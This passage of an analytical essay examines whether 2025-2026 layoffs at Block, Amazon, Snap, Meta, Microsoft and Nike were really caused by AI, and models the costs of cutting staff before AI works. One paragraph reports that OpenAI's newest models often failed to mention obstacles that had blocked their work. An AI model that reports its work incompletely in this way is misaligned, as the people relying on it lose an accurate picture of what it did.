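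This effect is limited, though, because cutting 40% of the engineers could raise the average to only 1.67 times its old level, even if those who left had made no changes at all. If Block cut engineers at about the same rate as other staff, the remaining 60% were making at least 2.5 times as many changes each, so the total rose by about half. If it cut a larger share of engineers than of other staff, the increase was smaller, and at a 60% cut there would have been none.

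Code changes also vary in size. An engineer with an AI agent may submit five small changes where she used to submit one large one. Block also reported that incidents per code change fell by more than 40% from the previous quarter. This suggests that the extra code was not careless, but the rate also falls when engineers split the same work into more changes.

The 15% figure is the best evidence of AI working without much help, but people using AI to varying degrees made the other 85% of the changes. The figure also dates from more than a month after the cut. Block was already using AI daily when it announced the layoffs, but its strongest evidence that AI could support a much smaller engineering team came later. Block appears to have cut engineering jobs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do, and to have been largely right about the coding.

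The evidence is weaker for everyone else. Block reported that all its employees were using AI tools by early April, but it did not report that the tools could do their jobs. Dorsey also planned for the company to do fewer things. In the February letter he promised "extreme focus" on four areas, and a company that narrows its plans can manage with fewer people whether or not the AI tools improve. Block had narrowed its plans before. Fortune (2024) reported that Dorsey had closed Cash App's British operation and canceled its planned expansion abroad.

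### Had Block simply hired too many people?

The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* argues that over-hiring and structural problems explain Block's 2026 cut better than AI does. Block grew from a few thousand employees in 2019 to around 13,000 in 2023, and Dorsey wrote to staff late that year that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue." He capped headcount and cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 more in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged.

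Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, partly because it built separate organizations for Square and Cash App, but said it had corrected this in 2024. Ahuja pointed to gross profit per employee:

| Year | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|
| 2019 | About $500,000 |
| 2024 | About $750,000 |
| 2025 | About $1 million |
| 2026 (target) | About $2 million |

The figure stayed at roughly $500,000 while Block was hiring fastest, so by this measure the staff grew only as fast as the business. That does not fit well with what Dorsey wrote in 2023. Her better point is that the figure had doubled by 2025. If over-hiring is measured against 2019, Block had more than corrected it before February 2026, so over-hiring does not easily explain cutting another 4,000 jobs.

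The jump to $2 million in 2026 doesn't help her case, because most of it comes from the job cuts. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18%, and dividing the larger profit among 60% of the staff almost exactly doubles gross profit per employee. A company that laid off 40% of its staff at random would report a similar jump, at least until the cuts began to reduce its profit.

The strongest evidence for ordinary cost-cutting comes from earlier in the same month. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported on February 7 that Block was already cutting jobs. Ten percent of the company is about 1,000 people, so if the 4,000 included them, up to a quarter of the cut was under way before Dorsey publicly credited AI.

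### Block since the layoffs

Block rehired a few people within weeks. *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that they worked in engineering, recruiting and creative roles, and that managers had argued for some of them. It found no sign of rehiring on a large scale. One of the employees had been laid off because of a "clerical error," according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). Four people out of 4,000 is far too few to show that the AI had failed, but the rehiring suggests that Block drew up its layoff list in a hurry.

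The business kept growing:

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 (before the cut) | $2.87 billion | 24% | $588 million |
| Q1 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% | $728 million |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | $864 million |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% | $923 million |

Adjusted operating income leaves out restructuring and some other costs. With those costs included, Block had an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter of 2026. By the end of September, the February plan had cost $495 million, and Block expected it to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*.

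At that rate the saving is $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter was $443 million higher than a year earlier, so the smaller payroll could explain about half of the improvement. Growth in the business would have to explain the rest, and much of that growth came from lending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the higher profit almost entirely to Cash App's loans, which rose 40% to $19 billion, and notes that loan losses were rising too. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also mention steady consumer spending.

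A lender can make 40% more loans without hiring 40% more people. Block has used machine learning to detect fraud and approve loans for over fifteen years, so some of the automation behind this growth is much older than the tools Dorsey credited. The results show that Block could run on about 6,000 people for at least two quarters without obvious damage to its sales, but not how much of the laid-off employees' work AI was doing.

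On November 4, the day after it reported those third-quarter results, Block told more employees it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert, an entertainment site summarizing a Business Insider report, says the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content, but gives no total. In February, Dorsey had chosen one large cut because repeated rounds were "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders. A second round suggests either that the tools had improved enough to take over more work or that Block wanted more savings than the first round had produced.

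Expected gains from AI best explain the engineering cuts at Block, since a working system was already doing part of the job. Expected gains and ordinary cost-cutting explain the cuts in other departments about equally well. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes a suspicion that was reasonable at the time, but AI was probably more than an excuse. Block would likely have cut some jobs in 2026 without AI, though probably not 4,000.

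### Amazon's two explanations

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Its executives have linked AI to a smaller workforce but denied that it caused these cuts. *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a tracker updated since publication, reports that Beth Galetti, a senior vice president, named advances in AI as one reason the company could operate with fewer people. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, has forecast a smaller corporate workforce, but he told investors after the October announcement that the cuts were not really about AI, "not right now at least," and described them as a matter of culture. A spokesperson also said that AI was not the reason for most of the cuts.

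These statements don't strictly contradict each other. A chief executive can expect AI to reduce the number of office jobs over several years and still cut 14,000 this year because the company has too many layers of management. Galetti spoke about efficiency in general and did not identify a system that had taken over particular jobs.

Duarte nevertheless counts all 30,000 as AI-related, and they make up about 9% of his worldwide total in both 2025 and 2026. His tracker is meant to cover layoffs where the company directly named AI or automation as a cause. But for 1,700 cuts at the chip equipment maker ASML, he quotes only the company's explanation that it was acting "at a moment of strength." His list is useful for finding cases, but being on it is weak evidence that a company blamed AI.

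An ordinary reorganization explains Amazon's layoffs at least as well as anticipation of AI does. Calling them AI washing would be unfair, since the company's chief executive played down AI's role. The second round, three months after the first, could mean that Amazon's managers were becoming more confident in AI, but it could equally be the second half of the same reorganization.

### Snap

In mid-April 2026 Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs, citing rapid advances in AI as one reason, Stoller reports. Snap had other reasons to save money, as it had reported a loss every year since it went public in 2017.

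If AI writes much of Snap's code, the explanation is more plausible, but that wouldn't show that the work of 1,000 people had gone away. The engineer in the example above still has 32 hours of work a week after AI takes over all of her coding. AI-written code would be even weaker evidence that any jobs outside engineering were no longer needed.

Snap's reference to rapid advances also describes the technology, not what the company had installed. An executive who has watched AI improve for a year may well cut jobs because he expects further progress. One who needs to stem losses could give the same explanation, so Snap's wording fits either motive equally well.

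Stoller's reporting suggests that some large employers could not have explained their own cuts much better. At a dinner for human resources executives that month, the head of human resources at an unnamed Fortune 500 company said of its layoffs, "We didn't have a lot of strategic intent."

### Did Meta and Microsoft cut jobs to pay for AI?

Meta and Microsoft both appear in Mullick (2026), in *Major layoffs of 2026*, and Duarte lists each among companies with at least 10,000 AI-related job cuts since 2024. LeadDev reports that observers suspected Meta of AI washing. But both companies build AI on a very large scale, so AI could have led to layoffs there even if it did none of the work of the people laid off.

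Microsoft's 2025 cuts show how this could happen. The company eliminated about 15,000 jobs in May and July. It cited organizational changes and fewer layers of management, and did not claim that AI had replaced the people it laid off. It was using AI, however. In April its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had estimated that software wrote 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Even if AI wrote 30% of the code for the engineer in the example above and none of it needed checking, she would save less than four hours a week.

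Microsoft had also said in January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 financial year. The job cuts appear too small to pay for that. If each job cost $300,000 a year, including benefits and shares, cutting 15,000 jobs would save $4.5 billion, or less than 6% of the planned spending.

The saving matters more because companies spread the cost of a data center over the years they expect to use the building and the chips. If Microsoft spread $80 billion evenly over ten years, its annual profit would fall by $8 billion, and a saving of $4.5 billion would offset more than half of that. An executive who has promised investors steady profits therefore has a reason to cut jobs when AI spending rises, even if no AI is ready to do the work. The $300,000 and the ten years are assumptions, but slightly different figures would lead to the same conclusion.

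Meta had a similar incentive. In January 2026 it told investors to expect capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that year, mostly driven by AI. Its payroll is one of the few large costs it can reduce quickly.

The cost of data centers gave Meta and Microsoft an incentive to cut jobs, but that doesn't prove it was their motive. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and Microsoft 10,000 in January 2023, before either was spending on this scale. Both blamed slower growth, and Meta also blamed over-hiring. They might have made further cuts in 2025 or 2026 even without data centers to pay for. Gartner's finance survey doesn't resolve the question, because it doesn't show what these two companies did.

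The layoffs at Meta and Microsoft therefore fit two explanations about equally well: the companies cut jobs to fund AI, or they cut jobs as an ordinary way to save money. A budget showing that managers set the number of job cuts to offset AI spending would settle the question, but companies rarely publish such documents.

### Nike, which did not credit AI

Nike had announced about 1,400 job cuts by late April 2026 and told staff that the cuts were for simplification and supply chain efficiency. Its revenue had fallen by 10% in its 2025 financial year, which also gave it an ordinary reason to save money.

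Forrester's question about a mature AI application doesn't apply to a company, such as Nike, that never said AI would do the work. Nike may well use AI in its supply chain, and some of the 1,400 may have lost work to it, but the reason Nike gave for its layoffs doesn't fit any of the four routes.

The contrast with Block depends heavily on how the companies worded their announcements. Dorsey's "smaller and flatter teams" would have fit Nike's announcement, and "simplification" would have fit much of Block's. If Nike's managers had added a sentence about intelligent tools, Challenger could have counted the same 1,400 jobs under AI.

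By November 2026, Block's language was closer to Nike's. Its notice to employees mentioned fewer roles, new reporting lines and "better tools to handle routine tasks," but not AI. Block had far more evidence of working AI by then than in February, when it attributed its entire cut to AI.

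## Why would a company name AI if something else caused the cuts?

Block's change of wording between February and November shows that the state of a company's technology doesn't fully determine what it says about a layoff. The audience matters too, because shareholders, employees, customers and politicians can react very differently to the same explanation.

### What the explanation can be worth to shareholders

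Researchers most often cite pleasing investors as the motive. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that cutting jobs ahead of AI lets executives tell the market, "I'm cutting-edge, I've adopted AI, and I've figured out savings." She called this a "very investor-friendly message," friendlier than admitting that the business is ailing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks 'AI Washing' Worries*. The research firm Oxford Economics made the same argument in January 2026, Fortune reported.

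A hypothetical example shows how much money could be at stake. A company makes $100 million a year in profit, and investors value it at 15 times that, or $1.5 billion. Cutting staff then raises its profit to $110 million.

| How investors read the cuts | What they pay | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is falling | 13 times profit | $1.43 billion |
| The company has become more efficient for good | 15 times profit | $1.65 billion |

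The cuts and profit are the same in both rows, but the company is worth $220 million more under the second reading, or 22 times the annual saving. If investors think demand is falling, the company is worth less than before the layoffs, even though it earns more. This happens whenever investors pay less than about 13.6 times profit. An executive who owns shares therefore has a strong reason to encourage the second reading, and crediting AI is an easy way to do it.

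### Why the advantage should fade

A company with falling sales can credit AI for layoffs as easily as one whose AI software works. Once investors learn this, they can no longer use that explanation to tell the two kinds of company apart.

Suppose many companies like the one in the example make the same cuts and all credit AI. Some have become more efficient for good, and the others are losing customers. Investors who can't tell them apart will pay the average value for each:

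| Share of the companies with a lasting gain | What investors pay for each | Change from $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | $1.65 billion | Up 10% |
| Half | $1.54 billion | Up 3% |
| About a third | $1.50 billion | None |
| One in ten | $1.45 billion | Down 3% |

If Gownder's nine in ten held for every company that credits AI, and all nine were hiding weak demand, investors should treat the announcement as bad news, and the companies with real gains would lose most. If instead half the companies had real gains and half had falling sales, investors who couldn't tell them apart would undervalue each company with gains by $110 million and overvalue each of the others by the same amount, at least until its next results showed the fall. Those results may be only a few months away, but that can be long enough for a company to raise the money it needs.

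A company with real gains from AI can try to set itself apart by publishing evidence that is harder to fake. It could report how many calls its AI resolves and how many of those customers call again, or issue a sales forecast that it would miss if demand were falling. Block made a similar forecast in February, projecting 18% growth in gross profit.

Companies may also keep attributing layoffs to AI after that explanation has stopped impressing anyone. If most employers give it, investors may suspect that an employer who gives no reason is hiding worse news.

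### How share prices reacted

Block is the best-known company that seems to have gained from attributing layoffs to AI. Its shares jumped on the news of the layoffs (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*). But Block announced the cuts together with strong quarterly results, and investors could expect the cuts to save a lot of money. The shares might have risen nearly as much if Dorsey had never mentioned AI.

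Block's share price reaction was also unusual. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. The average share price reaction to the AI layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the individual reactions were negative or close to zero.

In late 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts found that investors used to reward layoffs that were part of a strategic reorganization and punish those that followed falling sales, according to *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025). Most of the recent increase in layoff announcements came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as automation, yet their shares fell by an average of 2%. Shares in companies that cited restructuring fell further.

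The analysts thought investors didn't believe the companies. Those announcing layoffs had slower profit growth than similar companies in their industries, and their debt, interest costs and capital spending were growing faster. This suggests that many needed to save money. AI could still be the cause, because a company that borrows to build data centers and cuts staff to help pay for them would have similar finances.

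A third piece of evidence is weaker than its headlines suggest. The business channel CNBC followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, and by mid-May 2026 the shares of 13 were below their announcement-day price, by an average of about 25%, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the count, carried a headline saying that investors had long since stopped believing the story. But 23 coin tosses produce 13 or more heads about one time in three. The 25% average also leaves out the ten companies whose shares did not fall.

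The share prices in the count also reflect weeks or months of other news. Shares in Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, had fallen 54%, and investors may have worried that customers would use AI instead. (Fiverr isn't in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, although Briefs describes all 23 companies as members.) The list also includes Nike, down about 35%, which did not attribute the cuts it announced in April to AI.

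Crediting AI can help a company even if its share price stays flat. In the invented example, admitting to falling demand lowers the company's value by about 5%, so if its shares stay level after it credits AI, it has avoided that loss. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies that made similar cuts but gave different reasons. Goldman's finding that companies citing "restructuring" did worse than those citing automation comes closest, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

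The share price reactions in the autumn of 2026 have the same problem. PayPal and Microsoft shares rose slightly after the companies announced layoffs, while Volvo Cars fell sharply when it said that shrinking demand in Asia would force it to cut more jobs, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI浪潮推动企业裁员 美股财报季重组公告料同比增20%* (2026). Chris Armstrong, a strategist at the bank Berenberg, said that much depended on whether investors thought a company was adjusting while healthy or acting under pressure. The valuation example follows the same logic. But Volvo's investors had also just learned that demand in Asia was shrinking, which would have hurt the shares even without layoffs.

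Attributing layoffs to AI doesn't reliably raise a company's share price, though it may soften a fall. Executives may still do it because they remember Block rather than the dozens of companies whose shares barely moved.

### Avoiding blame for over-hiring and weak sales

An executive who blames layoffs on over-hiring is usually admitting his own mistake, whereas no one at the company caused the changes brought by AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Oxford Economics suspected some firms of using AI to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause was bad news, such as past over-hiring. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Martha Gimbel, who runs Yale University's Budget Lab, an economic policy research center, thinks some companies are covering for lower sales and profit margins after failing to cope with cautious consumers and geopolitical tensions.

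These are informed suspicions, but the figures Oxford Economics cited don't support applying them very broadly. In the first 11 months of 2025, employers attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. Most employers facing poor conditions were apparently willing to say so. In 2022, Meta openly blamed its layoffs on over-hiring.

Admitting to overhiring during the pandemic gets harder with time. A chief executive who gives that reason for a layoff in 2026 has to explain why the company took four or five years to correct the mistake, and blaming AI avoids that question.

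### Avoiding a quarrel over tariffs

Some companies may also want to avoid blaming the government. According to The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing*, Gimbel told The Guardian that there was "real hesitance" in parts of corporate America to criticize the economic effects of the Trump administration, because companies feared consequences. A company that loses money because of tariffs (taxes on imports) can avoid such criticism by attributing its layoffs to AI.

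Resume.org, a website for writing résumés, surveyed 1,000 US business leaders in September 2025. Among companies making or planning layoffs, 39% named tariffs and trade policy as a cause and 35% named AI, according to *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026* (2025). The most commonly named cause was economic uncertainty, at 55%.

This doesn't show that any of them publicly blamed AI. A company afraid of the White House can also cite "restructuring" or "economic conditions" without mentioning tariffs. Fear of the administration explains why a company would keep quiet about tariffs much better than why it would bring up AI.

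### Pushing staff to use AI, and customers to buy it

Crediting AI for a layoff also warns the remaining employees that they could be next if they don't learn to use AI tools. Block reported that all its employees were using such tools by early April, less than six weeks after its layoffs. The timing fits this motive, but managers can also simply tell employees to use the tools. This motive has the least evidence of those proposed.

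If executives do think this way, they may be making a mistake. Ma and his colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became sharply more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Ma argues that many employees resist AI because they have watched colleagues lose jobs to it or fear losing their own. Executives may not notice, since managers' comments about AI were consistently optimistic in about 10,000 transcripts of investor calls.

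Companies that sell AI have another reason to credit it for layoffs, since the cuts can advertise their products. Benioff's claim that Salesforce needed fewer "heads" was also a sales pitch for its customer service AI. But a seller can advertise its AI without layoffs. ServiceNow says that AI runs 90% of its service desk and that 85% of the people in the roles it replaced have retrained and moved to other work, according to TechTarget's *Stop blaming AI for layoffs* (2026). Many customers would probably find that more appealing. Amazon and Microsoft also sell AI, but Amazon played down AI's role in its recent layoffs and Microsoft cited organizational changes.

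Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has a large commercial interest in AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said there was "some AI washing where people are blaming AI for layoffs" they would have made anyway, along with some real displacement. Rogelberg reports that Altman said he didn't know the exact percentage and expected AI's effect on jobs to become "palpable" in the next few years.

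Altman's remark served two competing interests. OpenAI earns more if employers believe AI can do their employees' work, and it faces less public anger if people think employers are using AI as an excuse. News stories nevertheless presented the remark as a confirmation, since Altman might seem to have every reason to exaggerate what AI can do. David Stout, who runs an AI company, has argued that technology founders predict mass job losses partly to justify enormous investments. Altman named no companies and cited no data, so his remark is weak evidence that AI washing happens and doesn't show how common it is.

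### The survey in which managers admitted it

The most direct evidence of motive comes from another Resume.org survey, of 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025. Resume.org's *The Great Turnover* reports that 59% "admit they emphasize AI" when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes. They agreed that they do so because AI "plays better with stakeholders than saying the real reason is financial constraints," as quoted by HR Dive.

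The survey question is poorly worded because a manager who says yes is agreeing that the company stresses AI, that it does so for effect, and that the real reason is money. A manager whose company stresses AI because AI did reduce the work has no good answer. Only 17% said the description fit their company exactly, while 42% said it fit somewhat, which is hard to interpret.

A company can also stress AI's role without inventing it. In the same survey, 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 45% said it had had little or no effect on staffing. If 59% stress AI, then between 4% and 45% of companies both stress it and have seen little or no effect from it. The survey therefore can't establish whether companies rarely credit AI without cause or nearly half of them do.

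Hiring managers may not know why their company's leaders cut jobs or how they chose the wording of the announcement. "Stakeholders" can mean employees or customers as well as investors. Resume.org recruited the managers through Pollfish, an online polling platform. Any online poll of people with a particular job risks including the impostors that Yotzov and colleagues warn about.

The 59% is also hard to reconcile with what employers say in public, since they attributed under 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. Some of the gap may come from hiring freezes, which companies rarely announce, and from explanations that managers give only to their own staff. The survey is reasonable evidence that many managers think AI sounds better than a shortage of money, but it can't show what share of AI-attributed layoffs had another cause.

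### Why a company might hide AI's role

The same managers also have good reasons not to mention AI when they explain layoffs. Half of Americans fear that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Ma cites. The consulting firm Mercer found that the share of employees worried about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026, Quartz reports. A company that sells to the public, or needs its remaining employees to cooperate with the new software, may well prefer to call a layoff a restructuring.

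Blaming layoffs on AI can also create legal risk. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, warned of serious consequences if financial regulators think a company has misled its shareholders (Bracewell, 2026). He added that employees tend to know how much their employer uses AI, so they could contradict a false claim. An executive who isn't sure how much of a layoff to attribute to AI is safer not mentioning it, just as "no" was the safe answer on New York's WARN form.

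Many laid-off workers suspect that employers keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. In a survey of 1,000 Americans who had lost their jobs in the previous two years, 53% believed that AI or automation had played a part, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026). The other 31% may have been wrong, since frequent news about AI layoffs could easily lead people to suspect AI in their own. Resume Genius, the résumé company that sponsored the survey, offered an innocent explanation: layoffs rarely have a single cause, so employers use broad terms.

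The 22% is higher than employers' announcements would suggest. Of these workers, 39% had lost their jobs in the six months before the survey on July 29, 2026, according to Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026). Employers attributed to AI about 5% of the cuts they announced in 2025 and about 24% of those they announced from January to July 2026. If the workers' layoffs had followed the same pattern, only about 12% would have been told AI was a reason. Employers may be franker with the people they lay off than with the public, or the respondents may not be typical.

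Davenport and Srinivasan's survey is stronger evidence that companies hide AI's role. Far more executives said they had cut jobs in anticipation of AI than you would expect from the public announcements.

AI washing can be common even when employers also give other reasons for many layoffs that AI did cause. Suppose employers lay off 1,000 people, 100 of them because of AI. They name AI as the reason for 50 of the layoffs, but it caused only 20 of those. Then 60% of the layoffs attributed to AI are AI washing, yet the reported total of 50 is only half the true number, because employers gave different reasons for the other 80 layoffs that AI caused.

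## Does it pay to cut staff before the AI works?

Some executives who attribute layoffs to AI sincerely expect it to do the work soon, so they cut the jobs now. These cuts can still lose money, depending mainly on how likely the AI is to work and how much a failure would cost.

### The case for cutting early

AI improved so fast in 2026 that a plan based on what it could do in January was out of date by the end of the year. By November the strongest publicly available models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March the leading models scored under 1% on the ARC Prize Foundation's new reasoning test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), though people could solve all of it. In November Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator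 with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Reorganizing a large company also takes time, because managers have to redesign jobs, retrain people and give notice. A company that waits for proof that the AI works will finish later than one that starts now.

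The boldest argument for cutting first is that it forces the remaining staff to adopt the AI. People tend to keep working the way they know while there are enough of them to do so, and few volunteer to automate their own jobs. A team too small to work the old way has to use the AI or drop some of the work.

Competition adds to the pressure. An executive told Work Forward that the real threat was "a 10-person team" with a fundamentally different idea of how to build a company, rather than a rival that is 10% more efficient.

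These are good reasons to prepare early, but weaker reasons to start with layoffs. The ten-person team has no existing work to maintain, while a company that lays off 40% of its staff still has all its customers to serve.

### Why a capable model is not yet a working system

An insurer that wants AI to settle simple claims can buy access to one of the best models in an afternoon. But the model can't settle a claim until it can read the customer's policy, the repair bill and earlier letters, which may be stored in three computer systems. The insurer then has to test it on old claims and compare its decisions with those of experienced staff.

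The AI will still make mistakes. If it gets 98% of 10,000 monthly claims right, 200 are wrong, and staff who can't tell which 200 have to check them all. If a check takes three minutes and settling a claim used to take 12, a quarter of the original work remains. If the system can flag 1,000 doubtful claims that contain nearly all the errors, checking those takes 2.5% of the original time. Identifying doubtful claims can therefore save more staff time than raising accuracy from 98% to 99%.

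Even the newest models don't always report the problems they run into. In two tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced these omissions. But someone at each company that uses AI has to discover such problems and write the instructions.

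Someone also has to answer to the customer and the regulator when the insurer wrongly refuses a claim. A better model can help with some of this work, such as writing the software that connects the three systems, but people still have to decide who is responsible.

*AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, by Hoque, Davenport and Scade, cites a survey of 600 human resources leaders whose companies had made AI-driven layoffs in the year to February 2026. Of these leaders, 55% said the layoffs were not worthwhile because the AI needed more human oversight than expected. Nearly a quarter admitted that their companies had decided on layoffs without first testing the business case.

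### What a company can lose

Experienced employees know things that aren't in any manual, such as which supplier tends to bill twice or which old customer has a special contract. If they leave before the AI works, nobody can explain these exceptions to the people setting it up. TechSpot reports that in a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by the recruitment firm Robert Half, around 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge. In the same survey, 38% said they had underestimated the need for human quality control, and 35% had seen disappointing productivity gains.

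The remaining staff have to do the old work while learning to use the new tools. They may cope for a few months, but customers wait longer and mistakes become more common, as Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank found.

Layoffs also frighten the people who stay. Words related to anxiety appear 67% more often in employees' reviews of a company in the first year after a layoff and 90% more often in the second, according to Glassdoor's *Layoffs cast a long shadow*. Hoque and colleagues cite a survey of 5,400 American employees in which 44% of those at organizations that had made layoffs were engaged in their work, compared with 51% overall. Struggling companies make more layoffs and are probably gloomier places to work anyway, so the layoffs may not explain the whole gap. Both findings cover all layoffs, including those unrelated to AI.

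If the AI fails, the company has to hire again. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs*, based on the personnel records of companies that use its software, reports that laid-off employees who return are rehired after just under six months on average. They get a 5% raise, compared with 2% for colleagues who stayed. High performers are more than twice as likely as others to be rehired, which suggests that many companies laid off people they needed.

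Visier estimates the cost to the finance industry in 2024 at $19 million. The calculation assumes 83,000 layoffs at an average salary of $100,000, so the cost is only about 0.2% of the $8.3 billion in pay. The estimate covers the larger raises but leaves out severance, recruitment and the work nobody did in the meantime, which cost far more.

### A one-year example

An invented example compares these costs with the savings. An employee who costs $100,000 a year does work that brings in $130,000. AI would do the same work for $20,000. Severance costs $25,000, and refilling the job costs $40,000.

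The company can lay the employee off now, before it knows whether the AI will work, or wait a year to find out. If it cuts now and the AI works from the start, it earns 130, pays 20 for the AI and 25 in severance, and keeps 85. If the AI fails, nobody does the work for a year, and the company loses 65 on severance and rehiring. If it waits, it brings in 30, less 25 in severance if the AI works and it then lays the employee off.

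| | AI works | AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cut now | 85 | −65 |
| Wait a year | 5 | 30 |
| Difference from cutting now | +80 | −95 |

If p is the chance that the AI works, cutting now pays on average when 80 × p is more than 95 × (1 − p), which means p must be above 95/175, or about 54%.

Cutting early gains a company only the first year's saving of 80, however long the AI keeps working, because a company that waits gets the same saving from the second year on.

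The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Refilling the job costs 10, not 40 | 45% |
| The work brings in 110, not 130 | 48% |
| Colleagues cover half the work if the AI fails | 27% |
| A failure also drives away customers worth 40 | 63% |
| The AI costs 60, not 20 | 70% |

An early cut is less risky when rehiring is cheap or when the work is worth less to the company. If the remaining staff quietly absorb half of the work, the AI needs only about a one-in-four chance of working for an early cut to be worthwhile, because employees make up for much of the failure by working longer hours. That is the lowest figure in the table, and it may explain why some executives are so relaxed about cutting early.

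The cost of the AI is also uncertain. Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to TechSpot. At that pace, it would have spent three times its budget by the end of the year, but it has since capped spending per employee. The last row of the table shows the effect of tripling the cost.

If the work brings in less than the employee costs, whether the layoff pays hardly depends on the AI. Suppose the work brings in only 80, so that keeping the employee another year loses 20. If the company cuts the job and the AI fails, it would not refill the job, so it loses only the 25 in severance. A 6% chance that the AI works is then enough to justify the layoff, and over two years the layoff pays even without any AI. Gownder's word "scapegoat" fits this case well.

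### When cutting early fails even if the AI arrives

The example assumes that the AI works from the first day or not at all, but more often it arrives late. If it is certain to work, but only after six months, a company that cuts now ends the year with 30, because nobody does the work until July. A company that keeps the employee until July ends with 45. Rapid progress in AI is therefore a poor argument on its own for cutting early, since the employee brings in more than he or she costs every month until the AI arrives. If replacing people's work with AI takes 18 to 24 months, as Gownder estimates, the wait would be much longer.

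A short trial is usually better than cutting now or waiting a full year. The company keeps the employee for three months and pays 5 to run the AI alongside. If the AI works, the company lays the employee off and ends the year with 60. If it fails, the company ends with 25. Cutting now beats the trial only if the AI has more than a 78% chance of working, and waiting a full year beats it only if that chance is below 8%. But the trial has to be long enough to be reliable. Commonwealth Bank had several weeks of results from its voice bot and still misjudged the workload.

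If layoffs force people to adopt AI, as some argue, the cut itself raises the chance of success. If that chance is 40% with everyone still in place, waiting brings in 20 on average, and cutting now matches that only if it raises the chance to about 57%. Over several years a smaller increase would be enough, since a company whose AI works keeps saving 80 a year. But the layoff lowers the chance if it drives out the people who understand the work or makes the others unwilling to help. Much of the disagreement over early cuts is about which of these effects is larger.

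### Do companies that cut staff get more from AI?

Workforce reductions were about equally common at companies with high returns on AI and at those with low returns or worse results, according to a Gartner survey of 350 large-company executives described in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026). If layoffs forced people to make AI work, the companies that made them should have earned higher returns. Among executives whose companies had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions. The largest gains went to companies that used AI to make employees more productive instead of replacing them.

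The article's headline claim that layoffs are "failing to generate returns" goes further than the survey. The nearly equal rates mean that layoffs were associated with neither better nor worse results. The survey also mixed companies that cut jobs after their AI worked with those that cut in anticipation. Most of the cuts were modest, and Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst behind the study, described them as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts." The result is evidence against the idea that trimming a few jobs will make a company adopt AI, but it doesn't show whether a drastic cut like Block's would.

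Research on large American companies supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that companies which had adopted more AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. The gains may not have arrived yet. Outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may also find AI more attractive, which would hide a real benefit.

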